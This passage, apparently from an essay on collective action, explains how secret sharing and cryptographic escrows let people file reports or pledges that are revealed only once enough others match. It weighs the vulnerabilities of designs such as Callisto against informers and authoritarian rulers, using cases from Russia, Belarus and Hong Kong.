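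The main technique is secret sharing. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and there are three operators. The user picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x, and gives each operator one point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). An operator learns nothing about the secret from a single point, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the secret. With five operators, the user can draw a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, but the principle is the same.

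Each user first registers under her real name, with a certificate from an employer or passport office. Her computer creates several one-time keys and splits each one among the operators, who jointly stamp it without seeing it. They also store a scrambled code for each key next to her name.

To file a report, she connects through an anonymous network and shows one key with its stamp. The operators can tell that the key belongs to a registered user but not to whom. She sends the text encrypted and splits among the operators both the key that unlocks it and a code for the accused person and the offence. She also chooses how many matching reports the operators must have before they release hers.

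| Stage | What one operator learns | What takes a majority of operators |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The user's name | Her one-time keys |
| Filing | That some registered user has filed, and the number she chose | Her name, the accused and the text |
| Matching | Which reports match, among those waiting for the same number of others | The same as at filing |
| Release | The names and texts of the whole group | Nothing further |

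Suppose three people file matching reports and ask for groups of at least 2, 3 and 5. The operators release nothing, because the second person needs a group of three and the third needs five. If a fourth person files a matching report and asks for at least 3, the operators release the first, second and fourth reports. If a fifth person then files one and accepts a group of five, the operators release that report and the third.

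The operators compare only reports that are waiting for the same number of others. Without this rule, a spy working with one operator could file a report that required a total of 5,000 and learn which others matched it, with no risk of his own report being revealed.

This would help the organizer in Kuran's country of ten citizens, who had to guess how many signatures to require. Each citizen could file the size of the smallest protest he would join, counting himself: 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 11. The operators would release nine names, even if the third citizen asked for 4 instead of 3. But the escrow, like a pledge, would fail if the police had already detained the first citizen.

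Callisto chose a simpler design, in which the users hold the points (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018, *Callisto*). Each person's computer turns the perpetrator's identifier into a line and sends one point on it, and unlocking the reports takes points from two people. Someone who files twice sends the same point twice, so she cannot trigger a match by herself. Callisto's staff hold no key to the reports, so a court cannot order them to reveal what the reports say.

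Rajan and colleagues defend using one organization by arguing that people find it hard to trust a collective, because it is unclear who is accountable. They also object to registration, since the list of registered users shows who is likely to use the service. Arun and colleagues would register everyone in advance, for example when an employer hires them. That may work in a company, but a defence ministry would not enrol its officers in a service that helps them conspire against it.

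### When the adversary is a ruler

Arun and colleagues built a prototype and suggest that people could use their design to accuse a government, with thresholds of 50, 500 or even 5,000. Nobody is known to have used it that way. Opponents of rulers have used simpler tools, and their experience shows where a better tool would still be vulnerable.

In March 2021, allies of the jailed Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny asked supporters to register on a website and promised to announce a national protest once 500,000 had signed up. The site showed the total but not the names. With more than 450,000 registered, they called the protest early because Navalny's health was failing. That April someone leaked the registered email addresses, and Navalny's team blamed a former employee. Dozens of Moscow metro workers then lost their jobs, and their union linked the dismissals to the leak. If the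 team had split the data among several independent operators, no single employee could have leaked it.

Splitting the data does not protect users if the ruler runs the whole service. In 2021 BYPOL, a group of former Belarusian security officers in exile, invited people to register through a chatbot and wait for a signal to act. It claimed about 200,000 registrations. According to the Belarusian human rights group Viasna, the security services set up fake versions of the chatbot and prosecuted people who used them.

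A ruler can also join a genuine service. Suppose the ministers in the cabinet of ten use an escrow that releases names once six have signed, and three real opponents sign. If the ruler tells three loyal ministers to sign too, the escrow gives him the names of his opponents. Arun and colleagues rely on the release also exposing anyone who filed a false report. They assume that such a person fears the law or public opinion, but the ruler's agents need not fear either.

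Informers can do damage even if nobody orders them to trigger a release. If each minister who signs has a one in ten chance of being an informer, a genuine signer has only a 59 per cent chance that the other five are all genuine. Requiring eight names would guarantee six real opponents if there were at most two informers, but if those two refused to sign, all the other ministers would have to. An escrow still gives important protection if only four ministers sign and all are genuine, because nobody learns their names.

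The operators of a political escrow must also check that each signer is a different, real person without learning who it is. Before Russia's presidential election in March 2024, opposition politicians launched an app that let citizens cast a protest vote by scanning the chip in their passport. The app sent a mathematical proof that the passport was valid, without revealing the holder's name. In July 2025 Google published code that lets a phone prove one fact from an identity document, such as the holder's age, while hiding the rest. These methods stop ordinary citizens from signing more than once, but officials of the government that issues the passports could still do so by issuing extra ones.

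None of this protects an officer whose phone the police have seized or infected. Rajan and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the user's computer, and Arun and colleagues assume that users hide their internet addresses. In a country where few people use anonymous networks, using one may attract attention. Arun and colleagues suggest that the operators file decoy reports at random times, so that the date of a filing reveals little.

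### An anonymous total

An organizer could publish only the number of people who have signed. If an escrow announced that 4,000 army officers wanted the ruler gone, each officer would want to know whether the signers were real and the operators honest. He would also have to think that his colleagues believed the number, or it would not be common knowledge. A mathematical proof may convince specialists, but most officers would have to take the specialists' word for it. The AI employees who signed the "We Will Not Be Divided" letter in February 2026 had a milder version of this problem, since outsiders had to trust the organizers that the anonymous half of the signers were real.

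In July 2020, Hong Kong's opposition held an unofficial primary election to choose its candidates for the legislature. The day before the poll, police searched the office of the institute that ran the voting system. The organizers had hoped for 170,000 voters, and about 610,000 came. People could believe the total partly because they had seen the queues at the polling stations. Others could see who took part, although the votes themselves were secret. In November 2024, a court sentenced 45 of the organizers and candidates to between four and ten years in prison, but no voter is known to have been imprisoned merely for voting.

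An anonymous total, like a published poll, doesn't show how many people are willing to take a risk. An escrow that releases names gives stronger evidence of that willingness, because each signer has accepted that the others, and perhaps the ruler, will learn who he is.
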